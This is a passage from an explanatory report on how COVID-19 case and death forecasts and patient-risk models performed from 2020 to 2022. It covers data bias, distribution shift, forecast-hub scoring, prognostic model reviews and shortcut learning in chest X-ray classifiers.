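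Vaccination surveys elsewhere also had large errors. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with the official vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59. The survey estimates ranged from 10.7 percentage points too low to 17.8 points too high, with a median absolute error of 9.8 points.

A biased survey can still track changes well, as the Facebook survey did for cases, but only if the bias stays constant. In Germany, seven of the eight surveys that began between February and June 2021 gave figures that were too low, while nearly all later ones gave figures that were too high. Adjusting the later surveys by the earlier error would have made them less accurate.

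### People missing from phone data, and the effect of privacy rules

SafeGraph's data cover only people with a smartphone and at least one app that shares its location, so they are not a random sample. The data track children under 13 poorly, so Chang and colleagues did not estimate the effect of reopening schools. *Community Risk, Mobility Patterns, and COVID-19 Hospitalization Risk in Texas* reports that earlier checks found no systematic bias by race, income or education at county level. That is reassuring for county forecasts, but the data may still miss some groups within a neighbourhood, such as older people whose phones have no such apps. A planner who used visit counts to place test sites could then overlook them.

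Google's team checked its forecasts for a related problem. After adjusting for other differences between places, it found only small correlations between forecast errors and race, income, gender or population density. The data did not cover individuals, so the team could compare only places.

Companies had removed that detail to protect people's privacy. SafeGraph omits a neighbourhood from a place's visitor counts if fewer than two phones from that neighbourhood went there in a month. The index in Google's model kept only the typical distance that phones in a county or state travelled each day, relative to a period in February and March 2020. Arık and colleagues think that data on times of day, smaller areas and demographics could have improved the forecasts.

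Google protected its symptom search data with differential privacy, which adds random noise to published counts so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is included. The noise distorts small counts proportionally more than large ones. If it typically shifts a count by 10, a count of 5,000 searches changes by 0.2% and a count of 20 changes by 50%. Google withheld figures where the noise was too large relative to the count, which is why two-thirds of the hospital regions had no search data on an average day. Privacy protection therefore removes the most data from small areas, where McDonald and colleagues found that additional data helped most.

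Few developers of machine-learning models for infectious disease report looking for bias. Birdi, Patel and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Used in Communicable Disease Control* (2026), reviewed 209 studies that applied machine learning to infectious diseases at population level, 177 of them on COVID-19. Of the 209, 18 explicitly considered bias and 11 tried to reduce it. The review covers work indexed up to July 2022, so practice may have improved since. Some teams may also have checked for bias without reporting it.

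### When the learned relationships change

Even data from a perfect sample can mislead a model if their relationship with the epidemic changes. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift, and it was common during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The link between mobility and infections, for example, changes with immunity and new variants. Suppose the reproduction number is the product of R₀, movement relative to normal and the share of people still susceptible. In early 2020, with an R₀ of 2.5 and nobody immune, cutting movement to 60% of normal gives 1.5, and the epidemic grows. A year later, if vaccines and past infections have made 70% of people immune, normal movement gives 0.75, and cases fall although people are moving more. If a variant then doubles R₀ to 5, the reproduction number returns to 1.5 with no change in movement. A model that had learned the 2020 link between movement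 and cases would be wrong in both later periods.

The ratio of deaths to reported cases is equally unstable. If 1.5% of reported cases die, 100,000 cases in a week lead to about 1,500 deaths some weeks later. Vaccines prevent deaths more effectively than infections, so the share might fall to 0.5%, and a forecast based on the old ratio would be three times the actual number. Unreported home tests can raise the share, even though the disease is no more dangerous, because the official count then includes fewer mild cases. Kraemer, Tsui and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for modelling infectious disease epidemics*, warn that an epidemic can appear to decline simply because fewer tests are available.

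The correlation between many of COVIDcast's own indicators and case rates across counties dropped in February 2021. Reinhart and colleagues attribute this to the steep national decline in cases, which probably left less variation between counties for any indicator to match. The correlation between current and earlier case counts dropped at the same time, so the indicators themselves had not deteriorated.

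The usual remedy, which ARGO also used, is to refit the model often on recent data. Google's team retrained its model every day, and McDonald and colleagues refitted theirs for each forecast date on a 21-day window. A short window leaves less data, so they pooled all 306 regions to get 6,426 examples for each fit. Even with frequent refitting, a model adapts late. To learn how indicators relate to cases three weeks later, it needs examples whose outcomes are already known, so the indicators in its newest example are three weeks old. If a new variant began to change that relationship a week ago, at most a third of the examples in the window reflect the change.

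## How the COVID-19 forecasts scored, 2020–2022

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC set up with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, made it possible to compare many models, with and without mobility data, on the same weeks and places. The main study of its death forecasts is *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022). The paper's many contributors include academics, Microsoft and Google staff, a few unaffiliated individuals and two people who listed a high school as their affiliation.

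### The weekly routine

Each Monday, teams sent in forecasts of the cases and deaths that Johns Hopkins University would record in each of the next four weeks. A death forecast for one state and one week consisted of 23 numbers, called quantiles, which were the median and the two ends of each of eleven prediction intervals. Case forecasts, which also covered more than 3,000 counties, needed only seven quantiles.

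The organisers asked for unconditional forecasts, but most models assumed a particular course for policy and behaviour. Their prediction intervals did not account for the chance that this assumption was wrong, which is one reason to expect them to be too narrow.

The organisers combined the submissions into an ensemble on Monday evening or Tuesday morning, and the CDC usually published a summary on Wednesday. According to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's *2021 12 28 weekly report* (2021), 44 models took part that week. The ensemble at first averaged the models' values at each quantile, but from late July 2020 it used the median, which limits the effect of a single extreme submission. If five models put the upper end of an interval at 300, 320, 350, 400 and 9,000 deaths, the average is 2,074 and the median is 350.

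The organisers also ran the flat baseline model, whose intervals came from the size of past week-to-week changes.

### Deaths: two-thirds of the models beat the baseline

Cramer and colleagues scored forecasts from the 79 weeks between late April 2020 and late October 2021. They included only models that had forecast at least 25 of 51 locations in at least 47 of those weeks. Twenty-eight models qualified, including the hub's own ensemble and baseline. The results therefore leave out the many teams that joined briefly or gave up.

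Eighteen of the 28 models beat the baseline on the weighted interval score (WIS). The ensemble did best, with a relative WIS of 0.61. The table shows a selection of the models. Relative error compares only the central forecasts.

| Model | Relative WIS | Relative error | 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 0.66 | 90% |
| MechBayes (University of Massachusetts, compartmental) | 0.63 | 0.67 | 93% |
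| DeepCOVID (Georgia Tech, deep learning) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 84% |
| GLEAM (Northeastern University, simulation) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 71% |
| IHME, compartmental version | 0.79 | 0.82 | 59% |
| DeepGLEAM (GLEAM corrected by a neural network) | 0.83 | 0.78 | 91% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Covid19Sim (Harvard and others) | 1.02 | 0.85 | 34% |
| epiforecasts (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine) | 3.17 | 2.74 | 87% |

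Overconfidence worsened models' scores. Covid19Sim's central forecasts were 15% more accurate than the baseline's, but its WIS was slightly worse because two-thirds of later values fell outside its 95% intervals. IHME had by then replaced its original bell curve with a new model that clearly beat the baseline, though about four in ten outcomes still fell outside its intervals. The epiforecasts model had by far the worst score despite 87% coverage, so its misses and the widths of its intervals must at times have been enormous.

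DeepGLEAM uses a neural network to correct forecasts from GLEAM, a simulation of transmission. The two models' central forecasts were equally accurate. GLEAM's 50% intervals were too narrow, containing 37% of later values, while DeepGLEAM's were too wide, containing 70%. The comparison is loose because the two did not forecast exactly the same weeks.

No type of model dominated. The seven best individual models, all with a relative WIS of 0.75 or lower, included both models of transmission and models that only extrapolated trends. Four of the seven used data beyond counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. This agrees with the controlled tests of mobility and survey data, in which the extra data helped only modestly. Cramer and colleagues caution that the hub's records can't show whether extra data improves forecasts, since the models differed in too many other ways.

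Errors grew quickly with the forecast horizon, and across all teams they were about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. The baseline's average WIS rose faster, from 35.8 to 70.1, so the better models improved relative to it. Eleven models beat the baseline one week ahead, and 19 beat it four weeks ahead. The best average WIS at four weeks was 39.9, almost as good as the flat baseline's score at one week. Only two teams consistently forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their errors at 20 weeks were 2.9 to 4 times those at one week. Most of the increase came from failing to allow for new rises.

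The ensemble almost never made the best forecast for a particular state and week, and did so less often than any other model, as is expected of a median. But it was the only model to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time, and the only one to beat the baseline in every location. An agency cannot know which team will do best next month, so this consistency is more useful to it than an occasional best forecast.

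Two details slightly weaken these results. First, the baseline did badly when a state reported a large backlog of old deaths, because it carried the inflated count forward for four weeks. This gave an easy advantage to any model that smoothed over such jumps, although the rankings hardly changed when Cramer and colleagues removed individual outliers. Second, teams filed or updated 6% of the submissions more than 24 hours after the deadline. The teams said they were only fixing bugs and had used no later data, and Cramer and colleagues accepted this.

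### Cases: most models lost to the baseline for states

Reported cases rise before deaths do, so a reliable case forecast would have been the more useful of the two. Lopez and colleagues scored 9.7 million case forecasts from the end of July 2020 to December 2021, about 97% of them for counties. Only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline for states, and 11 did so for the country as a whole. (The paper's abstract says that most case forecasts beat the baseline, which these counts do not bear out.)

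Six models beat it at both scales: the hub's ensemble, Microsoft's deep-learning model DeepSTIA, entries from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the University of Southern California and Columbia University, and a model called LNQ-ens1. LNQ-ens1 had the best results on most measures. It combined three machine-learning models, and its team set the weights by hand each week based on the previous week's performance. It stopped submitting in June 2021, so its results don't include the Delta and Omicron waves, which were the hardest to forecast.

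DeepSTIA's result shows that deep learning could compete in live forecasting during a pandemic, but it is unknown why DeepSTIA did well. Teams gave the hub only brief descriptions of their methods, and Lopez and colleagues could not tell which features of any model accounted for its score.

The forecast intervals were much too narrow. Only LNQ-ens1's 95% intervals contained at least 90% of later values at every scale, and the worst model's contained 23%. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% at any scale. Coverage fell below 50% as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, and in November 2020 even the ensemble's intervals for the following week missed the observed value in more than half of the states and territories.

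Most models also did better, relative to the baseline, for states than for counties, and for large counties than for small ones. A few chance infections, which no model can predict, can greatly change a small county's count. Local officials, who would have had the most use for local forecasts, therefore got the least reliable ones.

### Why deaths were easier to forecast

Many of the people who will die in the next two weeks are already ill and included in the case counts. A team can therefore get a reasonable forecast of deaths by multiplying recent cases by the share of patients who die and shifting the result by a few weeks. The standard surveillance data include no similar early indicator for cases, because most of the cases that health departments will report in three weeks come from infections that have not happened yet.

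Future infections depend on the reproduction number, and an error in estimating it compounds with each round of infection, which takes less than a week with SARS-CoV-2.

Deaths also change more smoothly than cases. In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) point out that the time from infection to death varies more between people than the time from infection to a positive test. A sudden jump in infections therefore produces a sharp jump in cases but a lower and longer rise in deaths. Death reports also contained fewer errors and needed fewer revisions than case reports, and in 2021 vaccination changed the number of deaths only gradually.

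Lopez and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to this advantage. Deaths are predictable partly because they lag behind infections, so by the time a forecast shows deaths rising, the infections behind much of the rise have already occurred and restrictions can no longer prevent them. Such a forecast can still help a hospital prepare.

### Turning points

Models forecast too few cases and deaths when the epidemic was growing and too many when it was shrinking. A model that learns from recent weeks extends the recent trend, or a weaker version of it. If weekly cases rise 30% a week, from 1,000 to 1,300 to 1,690, extending the trend gives 2,856 two weeks later. If cases instead peak in the third week and fall to 1,200 two weeks later, that forecast is too high by 1,656, while a flat forecast of 1,690 is too high by only 490. At the start of a wave, forecasts are too low because the recent weeks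 are flat and the model has no rise to extend. Reporting delays make this worse, since infections have usually been rising for a week or more before the counts do.

Lopez and colleagues measured the lag by using estimates of the reproduction number to sort each state's weeks into growth, peak, decline and trough. They counted a forecast as predicting an increase if its whole 50% interval lay above the latest count. These forecasts were more common at the peak, when growth was about to end, than in any other phase. Overall, the most common forecast was for no clear change.

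Taking the median protects an ensemble from one absurd forecast, but it may also hide early warnings. If four of nine models correctly predict that cases will double and five predict no change, the median forecast is no change.

The ensemble's performance on deaths varied from wave to wave. In North Dakota's wave in late 2020 and in one of Florida's, its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the values later observed. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but they were too wide to give much guidance. The ensemble's worst month-ahead forecasts came in early December 2020, when 15 of 26 other models did better.

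Cramer and colleagues warn against picking the models that did best at turning points. A model that predicts a surge every week will look excellent in a test that includes only surges, so a fair test also has to include the quiet weeks when that model wrongly predicted one.

### How a flat forecast could win

The baseline beat most of the case models even when cases were rising or falling quickly, which is when it should do worst because it always predicts no change. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wider intervals.

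For example, suppose a state reported 1,000 cases last week. One model correctly predicts a rise but gives too narrow an interval for its size. The baseline predicts 1,000 again, with a wide interval. The state then reports 1,600. The table scores both forecasts with the WIS formula, using only the median and the 95% interval.

| | Confident model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1,200 | 1,000 |
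| 95% interval | 1,100–1,300 | 500–1,500 |
| Half the median's error | 200 | 300 |
| 95% interval, weighted | 305 | 125 |
| **WIS (sum ÷ 1.5)** | **337** | **283** |

The confident model predicts the right direction and has the better median, but it still scores worse than the baseline. Had the state reported 1,250 cases, the model would have scored 20 and the baseline 100. Such a team could fix the problem by widening the interval around the same median. An interval of 800–1,600 would have given the model a score of 147 in the surge, about half the baseline's.

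The baseline is still of little use to a hospital for planning, because it only forecasts that next week will be like this week, within a wide range. When a model scored worse than the baseline, its stated confidence was unjustified, and a planner who relied on its upper limit would have prepared for too few patients.

### Behaviour left out of the models

Only three of the 26 case models let behaviour change during the forecast period, and Lopez and colleagues say that research on how behaviour and transmission affect each other has lagged. Modelling behaviour is also hard in practice, because a team would have to predict what governors will order and how far people will comply, and in 2020 there were hardly any past examples to learn from. Purely statistical models have no term for behaviour and reflect a change only after the counts have moved.

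The results of the three models that did include behaviour don't show that it helped. Columbia's model beat the baseline for cases at both scales, but UCLA's and MIT's did not. (MIT's model, DELPHI, is unrelated to the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon.) For deaths, the relative WIS was 0.92 for Columbia, 0.99 for MIT and 1.37 for UCLA. Three models are too few to judge whether including behaviour helps, and a wrong assumption about behaviour can make a forecast worse than having no assumption at all.

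### The CDC withdraws its case forecasts

The CDC's public pages presented case forecasts with some caution from the start. In mid-December 2020, near the height of the winter wave, CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020) projected that weekly cases would likely decrease over the next four weeks in nine states and territories and increase in seven, with uncertain or stable trends in the rest.

The agency stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, after coverage had dropped in one surge after another. For the last set, posted as Omicron spread, the ensemble's WIS was the worst (highest) recorded at every geographic scale, and in most places reported cases fell outside the 95% interval even one week ahead. In January 2022, the US health department's page *COVID-19 Forecasts* (HHS, 2022) said that recent case forecasts had shown low reliability and warned against using the ensemble to decide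 whether or when trends in cases, hospitalisations or deaths would change rapidly.

In the weeks that mattered most, outcomes fell outside the ensemble's 95% intervals more often than inside them, and people who read such an interval on a government website take it at face value. The withdrawal may still look harsh because the ensemble had beaten the baseline on average in every phase of the epidemic, but a relative score only shows which of two forecasts is better.

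Influenza forecasters had similar difficulties. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline for hospital admissions in the first season, and 12 of 18 did in the second. The ensemble ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second, and it also had trouble when admissions changed quickly.

### The European hub and RespiCast

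In March 2021, ECDC opened a forecast hub modelled on the American one. Sherratt and colleagues evaluated its first year, in which teams submitted forecasts from 48 models for 32 countries. The period included mass vaccination, Delta and the first Omicron wave, which reached different countries at different times.

The ensemble's median relative WIS was 0.71, while the median for the individual models was 1.04, slightly worse than the baseline. The ensemble scored better than 83% of the individual models' scores for cases and 91% for deaths. As in the United States, its accuracy fell more with longer horizons for cases than for deaths. Its relative WIS for cases worsened from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead, barely better than a flat line, while for deaths it moved only from 0.69 to 0.76. Its intervals for cases were accurate at one week but increasingly too narrow after that.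 Sherratt and colleagues advise users to rely more on death forecasts than case forecasts beyond two weeks.

The hub began by averaging the models and switched to the median in July 2021, after some extreme submissions had made the ensemble's intervals far too wide. Sherratt and colleagues later recalculated the ensemble for the whole year using both methods. For deaths one week ahead, the average scored 1.81 relative to the baseline and the median 0.61, where lower is better, so a few bad submissions were enough to make the averaged forecast worse than the baseline.

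Giving more weight to models with good records made little difference to the European median ensemble. In the United States, more complex combinations were modestly more accurate, but their performance varied more. Past scores are a weak guide because the best model in one phase is often not the best in the next. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with weights that shift quickly towards whichever models are currently doing well. The method improved the WIS on three American waves, but simple averages stayed competitive and 95% coverage was still too low on average. The tests used final, revised case counts, so live results would probably be worse.

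In November 2023 ECDC expanded the hub into RespiCast, which also forecasts influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) covers 26 countries over the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. The ensemble beat both the baseline and the individual models in most countries and weeks, although its intervals were again somewhat too narrow. It did less well in some weeks, probably because fewer teams took part, reports arrived late or the data were noisy. Relying on volunteers is a weakness, because an ensemble of only a few models loses much of its protection against a bad one.

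### Scenario projections compared with events

Forecasts this short are little help with decisions such as how many booster doses to order for the autumn. For those decisions, the CDC and other agencies used the US Scenario Modeling Hub, which published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. Four to nine teams contributed to each round, and the projections ran from 12 weeks to a year ahead.

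Howerton and colleagues checked the scenarios' assumptions before the results. The low and high values in each set of scenarios were meant to lie on either side of what would happen, and they did in 14 of the 19 pairs that the evaluators could check. New variants disrupted the assumptions far more than wrong guesses about vaccination did. Unforeseen variants affected seven of the 14 rounds, and one further round was never published because Omicron emerged before its release. The organisers took five weeks on average to get from agreed scenarios to published projections, a long time when a variant is spreading fast.

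For weeks in which a scenario had stayed close to reality, the 95% intervals of the ensemble of scenario projections contained about 79% of observed values, compared with about 40% for the typical individual model. The ensemble's weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better, was lower than that of a forecast of no change by 46% for cases, 39% for hospital admissions and 58% for deaths. Its score was worse than that of the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead forecasts, by 41% for admissions and by a factor of two for deaths. The forecasts had the advantage of much more recent data for most of the weeks, but the projections also had an advantage because the evaluators picked the most realistic scenarios with hindsight.

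If the models are right about transmission, the scenario with the most accurate assumptions should give the best projection. It did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a scenario with less accurate assumptions did as well or better, so some good scores came from errors that cancelled out.

The projections were poor at predicting increases. Howerton and colleagues classed each week in each state as increasing, flat or decreasing relative to two weeks earlier. The ensemble's median was right 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing and 34% for assuming that the current trend would continue. It correctly predicted only 24% of the increases and predicted a decrease for another 23%. The four-week forecasts were also right 43% of the time overall.

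The projections badly missed the timing and size of the 2021 Delta wave, even though the assumed range for Delta's transmissibility was correct. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded faster than expected, that Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and that people had relaxed during the quiet early summer. Over three months, the projections for the first Omicron wave tracked the weekly figures well and were more accurate than the four-week forecasts for cases and hospital admissions. The teams had early data from South Africa, people's behaviour stayed fairly stable, and Omicron infected so many people who were already immune that differences between states mattered less.

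Good scores in such a test do not guarantee good advice. In 2022 the projections informed the US recommendation to offer updated boosters to a wide range of ages, and the useful number was the difference between a scenario with the boosters and one without. Only one of the two scenarios could happen, so that difference cannot be checked directly against reported admissions.

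## Models that predicted illness in individual patients, 2020–2022

The forecasts and projections described so far estimate how many people will fall ill. Hospitals also had to decide which patients needed a bed, and from early 2020 researchers built hundreds of models to help. Some estimated the chance that a patient had COVID-19, often from a chest X-ray or CT scan. Others estimated the chance that a person would need intensive care or die. The models ranged from points scores that a nurse could add up by hand to deep neural networks.

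These models could help hospitals plan beds as well as triage patients, because adding up patients' individual risks gives a forecast of demand. If 200 patients have an average 10% risk of needing intensive care, the hospital should expect to need about 20 intensive-care beds. Outside researchers have probably audited these models more thoroughly than any other AI models of the pandemic.

The largest audit is *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), a "living" review in the medical journal BMJ that was updated four times, the last in 2022. The team screened 126,978 titles and found 731 models or tests of models. The final version sets aside the 125 for diagnosis because widespread testing had made them less useful. Of the other 606, which concern prognosis (what will happen to a person), 381 are new models and 225 are tests of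 existing models on new data. Nearly all date from the first year of the pandemic.

### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

A prognostic model has to rank patients correctly by risk, an ability statisticians call discrimination. They usually measure it with the C index, the chance that a patient who had the outcome received a higher predicted risk than a patient who did not. Suppose a model gave risks of 40% and 15% to two patients who died, and 20% and 5% to two who survived. There are four pairs of one death and one survivor, and the model ranked three correctly. Its one error was putting the 15% patient below the 20% one. The C index is therefore 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. For a yes-or-no outcome, the C index equals the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which most imaging studies report.

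The predicted risks also have to match what happens, which is calibration. If the modeller halved all four risks above, the ranking and the C index would stay the same, but a hospital that added up the risks to plan its beds would prepare half as many. A common check fits a line between the predicted risk and the true one:

$$\text{logit}(\text{true risk}) = a + b\,\text{logit}(\text{predicted risk})$$

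A well-calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. If a is 0 but b is only 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. Models that fit their original patients too closely typically make predictions that are too extreme in this way. Hospitals can recalibrate a model by estimating a and b from data on their own patients and correcting the predictions, which leaves the ranking of patients by risk unchanged.

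Only 156 of the 606 models and tests came with a calibration plot. For most of the others, a doctor could learn how well the model ranked patients but not whether about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk had the predicted outcome.

### The four areas of PROBAST

Wynants and colleagues judged each study with PROBAST, a checklist of 20 questions that a steering group developed with the help of 38 experts. *PROBAST* (2019) defines bias as a shortcoming in a study's design, conduct or analysis that distorts the estimate of how well a model predicts. The questions fall into four areas. For each area, the table gives the main concern and the share of the 606 models and tests that the reviewers rated at high risk of bias.

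| Area | Main concern | High risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Did the data come from a suitable source, and did the researchers exclude the right people? | 18% |
| Predictors | Would a doctor have every input at the moment of using the model? | 4% |
| Outcome | Did the researchers define the outcome in the same way for everyone, and without using the predictors? | 17% |
| Analysis | Were there enough patients, and did the researchers handle missing data, validation and calibration properly? | 87% |

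A model rated at high risk in any one area is also rated at high risk overall. Such a model will probably do worse in practice than its developers reported, though it may still be useful. For a quarter of the models and tests, the reviewers rated every area except analysis at low risk, so the researchers had collected sound data and then analysed them badly.

### Why 545 of 606 were at high risk

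Wynants and colleagues rated 545 of the 606 models at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. The most common fault was too little data, in 67% of cases. The median new model used data from 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome it predicted.

Seventy-four events is a small number because hospital records contain dozens of measurements for each patient, and some will match the outcome by chance. If four of eight patients died, a blood marker that is unrelated to the disease and high or low at random has a 1 in 128 chance, or 2 × (1/2)⁸, of perfectly separating the deaths from the survivors. A researcher who tries 100 such markers has a 54% chance of finding at least one that separates them perfectly. That marker has a C index of 1 in these eight patients but would average 0.5 in the next eight. This is overfitting, which was also a risk when Google's engineers chose queries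 for Flu Trends.

Holding some patients back for a test helps only if their data were not used to choose the marker. If the researcher picks the marker using all eight patients and then "tests" it on four of them, it will again look perfect. Wynants and colleagues found that some studies made this mistake by not repeating every modelling step in the validation. The developers of 96 models did no validation.

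Some studies introduced another error by leaving out patients who had neither died nor gone home when data collection ended. Suppose that, of 100 admitted patients, 15 have died, 45 have gone home and 40 are still in hospital. Without the 40, the death rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%. If five of the 40 later die, the true rate is 20%, and the model's predicted risks will tend to be too high. If more than ten die, they will tend to be too low. Partly for this reason, the share of hospital patients who died ranged from 8% to 46% across studies.

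A few developers had no data on COVID-19 outcomes. Eight of the 13 models for the general population predicted a substitute outcome, such as admission for pneumonia or influenza in earlier years. This was understandable in early 2020, but it assumed that COVID-19 endangered the same people to the same degree as the substitute illness.

The developers of 69% of the new models did not publish the underlying equation, so other hospitals could not easily recalculate the predictions, or check and repair the models. Yet about four in ten came in a form that doctors could use at once, such as a web calculator or a points score.

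### The models that held up

Seven of the new models were at low risk of bias, and an eighth, by Xie and colleagues, did well in a sound test by other researchers. The table lists the seven, with the QCovid models for men and women sharing a row for each outcome. All the C indexes were calculated on data from hospitals or general practices that had not supplied data for building the model.

| Model | What it predicts | People used to build it (number with the outcome) | C index |
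|---|---|---|---|
| QCovid, death | Death with COVID-19, in the general population | 6.1 million (4,384) | 0.93 |
| QCovid, admission | Hospital admission or death with COVID-19, in the general population | 6.1 million (10,776) | 0.85–0.86 |
| PRIEST | Death or organ support within 30 days, in emergency departments | 11,773 (2,440) | 0.80 |
| Carr | Intensive care or death within 14 days, in hospital | 1,276 (389) | 0.79 |
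| ISARIC4C Deterioration | Ventilatory support, critical care or death, in hospital | 66,705 (28,140) | 0.77 |

The QCovid models have the best C indexes partly because their task is easier. A general population includes many young, healthy people whom almost any model would rank at lower risk than the old and ill, whereas hospital patients are more alike.

Advanced methods had little to do with why these models remained reliable. Even the smallest had five times as many events as the median model, and the large ones had thousands, so they were unlikely to fit chance patterns. They used inputs that doctors already expected to matter and that were on record when the prediction was needed. QCovid uses age, ethnic group, deprivation, body mass index and existing illnesses. PRIEST and Carr's model add a few items, such as age, to NEWS2, a score already used in British hospitals that combines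 measurements such as breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature. The developers also tested the models elsewhere and examined calibration. When QCovid underestimated the risk of the people at highest risk, its developers recalibrated it.

The review's abstract reports C indexes of 0.77 to 0.93 in low-risk development studies and 0.56 to 0.78 in low-risk external validations. The two ranges cover mostly different models, and the first also includes results from new sites, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much performance dropped when models moved to new patients. Carr's model is in both, with 0.79 in its own study and 0.78 for a slightly earlier version in the independent validation. The lower range mainly shows how the typical model from early 2020 performed when properly tested.

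All 22 of the low-risk external validations came from one study of 411 patients at a single British centre, so the figures are imprecise. Some models did hardly better than chance. One by Yan and colleagues, which predicted death in hospital, scored 0.58, with a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.67. Few of the new models clearly beat scores from before the pandemic. Wynants and colleagues show that REMS, an older emergency score, and Xie's model both reached 0.76 for death in hospital. NEWS2, another older score, reached 0.78 for deterioration within one day. Carr's model matched it over 14 days, which is a harder task.

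Calibration also worsens over time. As with the death forecasts, vaccination lowers the true risk while a model from 2020 still predicts the old risk. The ranking of patients may hardly change, so the C index could stay high while every predicted risk is far too large. Tests of the models at low risk of bias, done after the review's search ended, showed that doctors and officials should use them with care. Wynants and colleagues advise updating an existing model for a new place or period, which takes less data than building a new one.

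### None of 62 imaging models was fit for clinical use

In early 2020 laboratory tests were scarce, and many teams hoped a neural network could recognise COVID-19 on a chest image. Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed papers on such models published between 1 January and 3 October 2020. According to the University of Cambridge, where Roberts worked, their search found 2,212 studies, of which 415 passed a first screening and 62 also passed a quality check. None of the 62 models was fit for clinical use.

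Some teams tested a model on the same images they had trained it on, and many had too few images or images from only one hospital. Few worked with radiologists. Several used children's scans as the images without COVID-19 and adults' scans as the images with it, so a model could score well by telling children from adults.

The Cambridge team also blamed "Frankenstein datasets", public collections that people had merged and re-released under new names. A team could train a model on one collection and test it on another without knowing that the second contained the first. Because of this information leakage, the test measured how well the model had memorized its training images.

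In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021) examined COVIDx, a popular merged collection of X-rays in three classes: normal, pneumonia and COVID-19. Of the 4,305 "pneumonia" images from one source, only 264 had that label in the original data. The rest showed other problems, such as fluid around the lungs. The normal class contained only healthy lungs, but hospital patients without pneumonia often have another lung disease. Both choices made the task easier than the one doctors face.

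They then trained three published models on COVIDx and tested them on other public images and on X-rays from the Leeds hospitals in England. The table gives the share of images each model classified correctly.

| Model | COVIDx | Other public images | Leeds hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 88% | 43% | 45% |
| CoroNet | 88% | 35% | 22% |
| COVID-Net | 86% | 38% | 44% |

Of the 1,369 Leeds images, 611 showed patients with COVID-19, so answering "COVID-19" every time would have been right 45% of the time. None of the three models did better than that. Models normally lose some accuracy at a new hospital, and the Leeds task was harder, but a model that is no more accurate than always giving the same answer is of no use to a doctor.

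### Shortcut learning

Many of these models had learned to recognise where an image came from, which researchers call shortcut learning. Suppose hospital A treats only COVID-19 patients and tapes a round marker to every X-ray, while hospital B has only healthy patients and uses a square marker. A developer trains a model on 100 images from each. The rule "round marker means COVID-19" is right for all 200 images, and for any others the developer holds back from the same hospitals for testing. Hospital C also uses round markers, but only 20 of its 200 patients have COVID-19. The rule flags all 200 and is right for 20, an accuracy of 10%. If A and B had each supplied images from 50 patients with the disease and 50 without, the rule would have been right only half the time in training, and the model would have had to use differences in the lungs instead.

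Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, showed that a network could identify which dataset a chest X-ray came from even with most of the lungs hidden. They covered the centre of each image with a black square and trained a network to name the source dataset. With the largest square, its AUC for telling any two of the four datasets apart was between 0.93 and 0.999. In most published studies, all the COVID-19 images came from one of those datasets, so a model could have scored that well by recognising the dataset, without using the lungs.

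When Maguolo and Nanni tested a COVID-19 detector on negative images from a dataset not used in its training, its AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68. They also cite a team that used its own hospital's images for patients both with and without COVID-19 and reported an AUC of 0.80. That result was far less impressive than the 98% accuracy of one early study, but much more believable.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) then ran a six-step experiment to find out which clues the networks used.

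1. They assembled two datasets. The first copied the usual recipe, with 408 COVID-19 images that came mostly from figures in scientific papers and 112,120 images without the disease from one American hospital. The second took both groups from the Valencia region of Spain, which should have made the groups more alike.
2. They trained networks on each dataset, then tested them on unseen images from the same dataset and from the other one. Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on its own images and lost half of their performance on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish dataset also did much worse on the other.
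3. They tested other explanations. Simpler models lost just as much. So did a version that counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.
4. They drew saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but often the letters that show the patient's left or right side, arrows, the image's edges, or the diaphragm.
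5. They trained a second kind of network to redraw a negative X-ray until it resembled a positive one, and the reverse. It changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. The redrawn images usually fooled the original networks.
6. They edited images by hand. In one pair, they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size.

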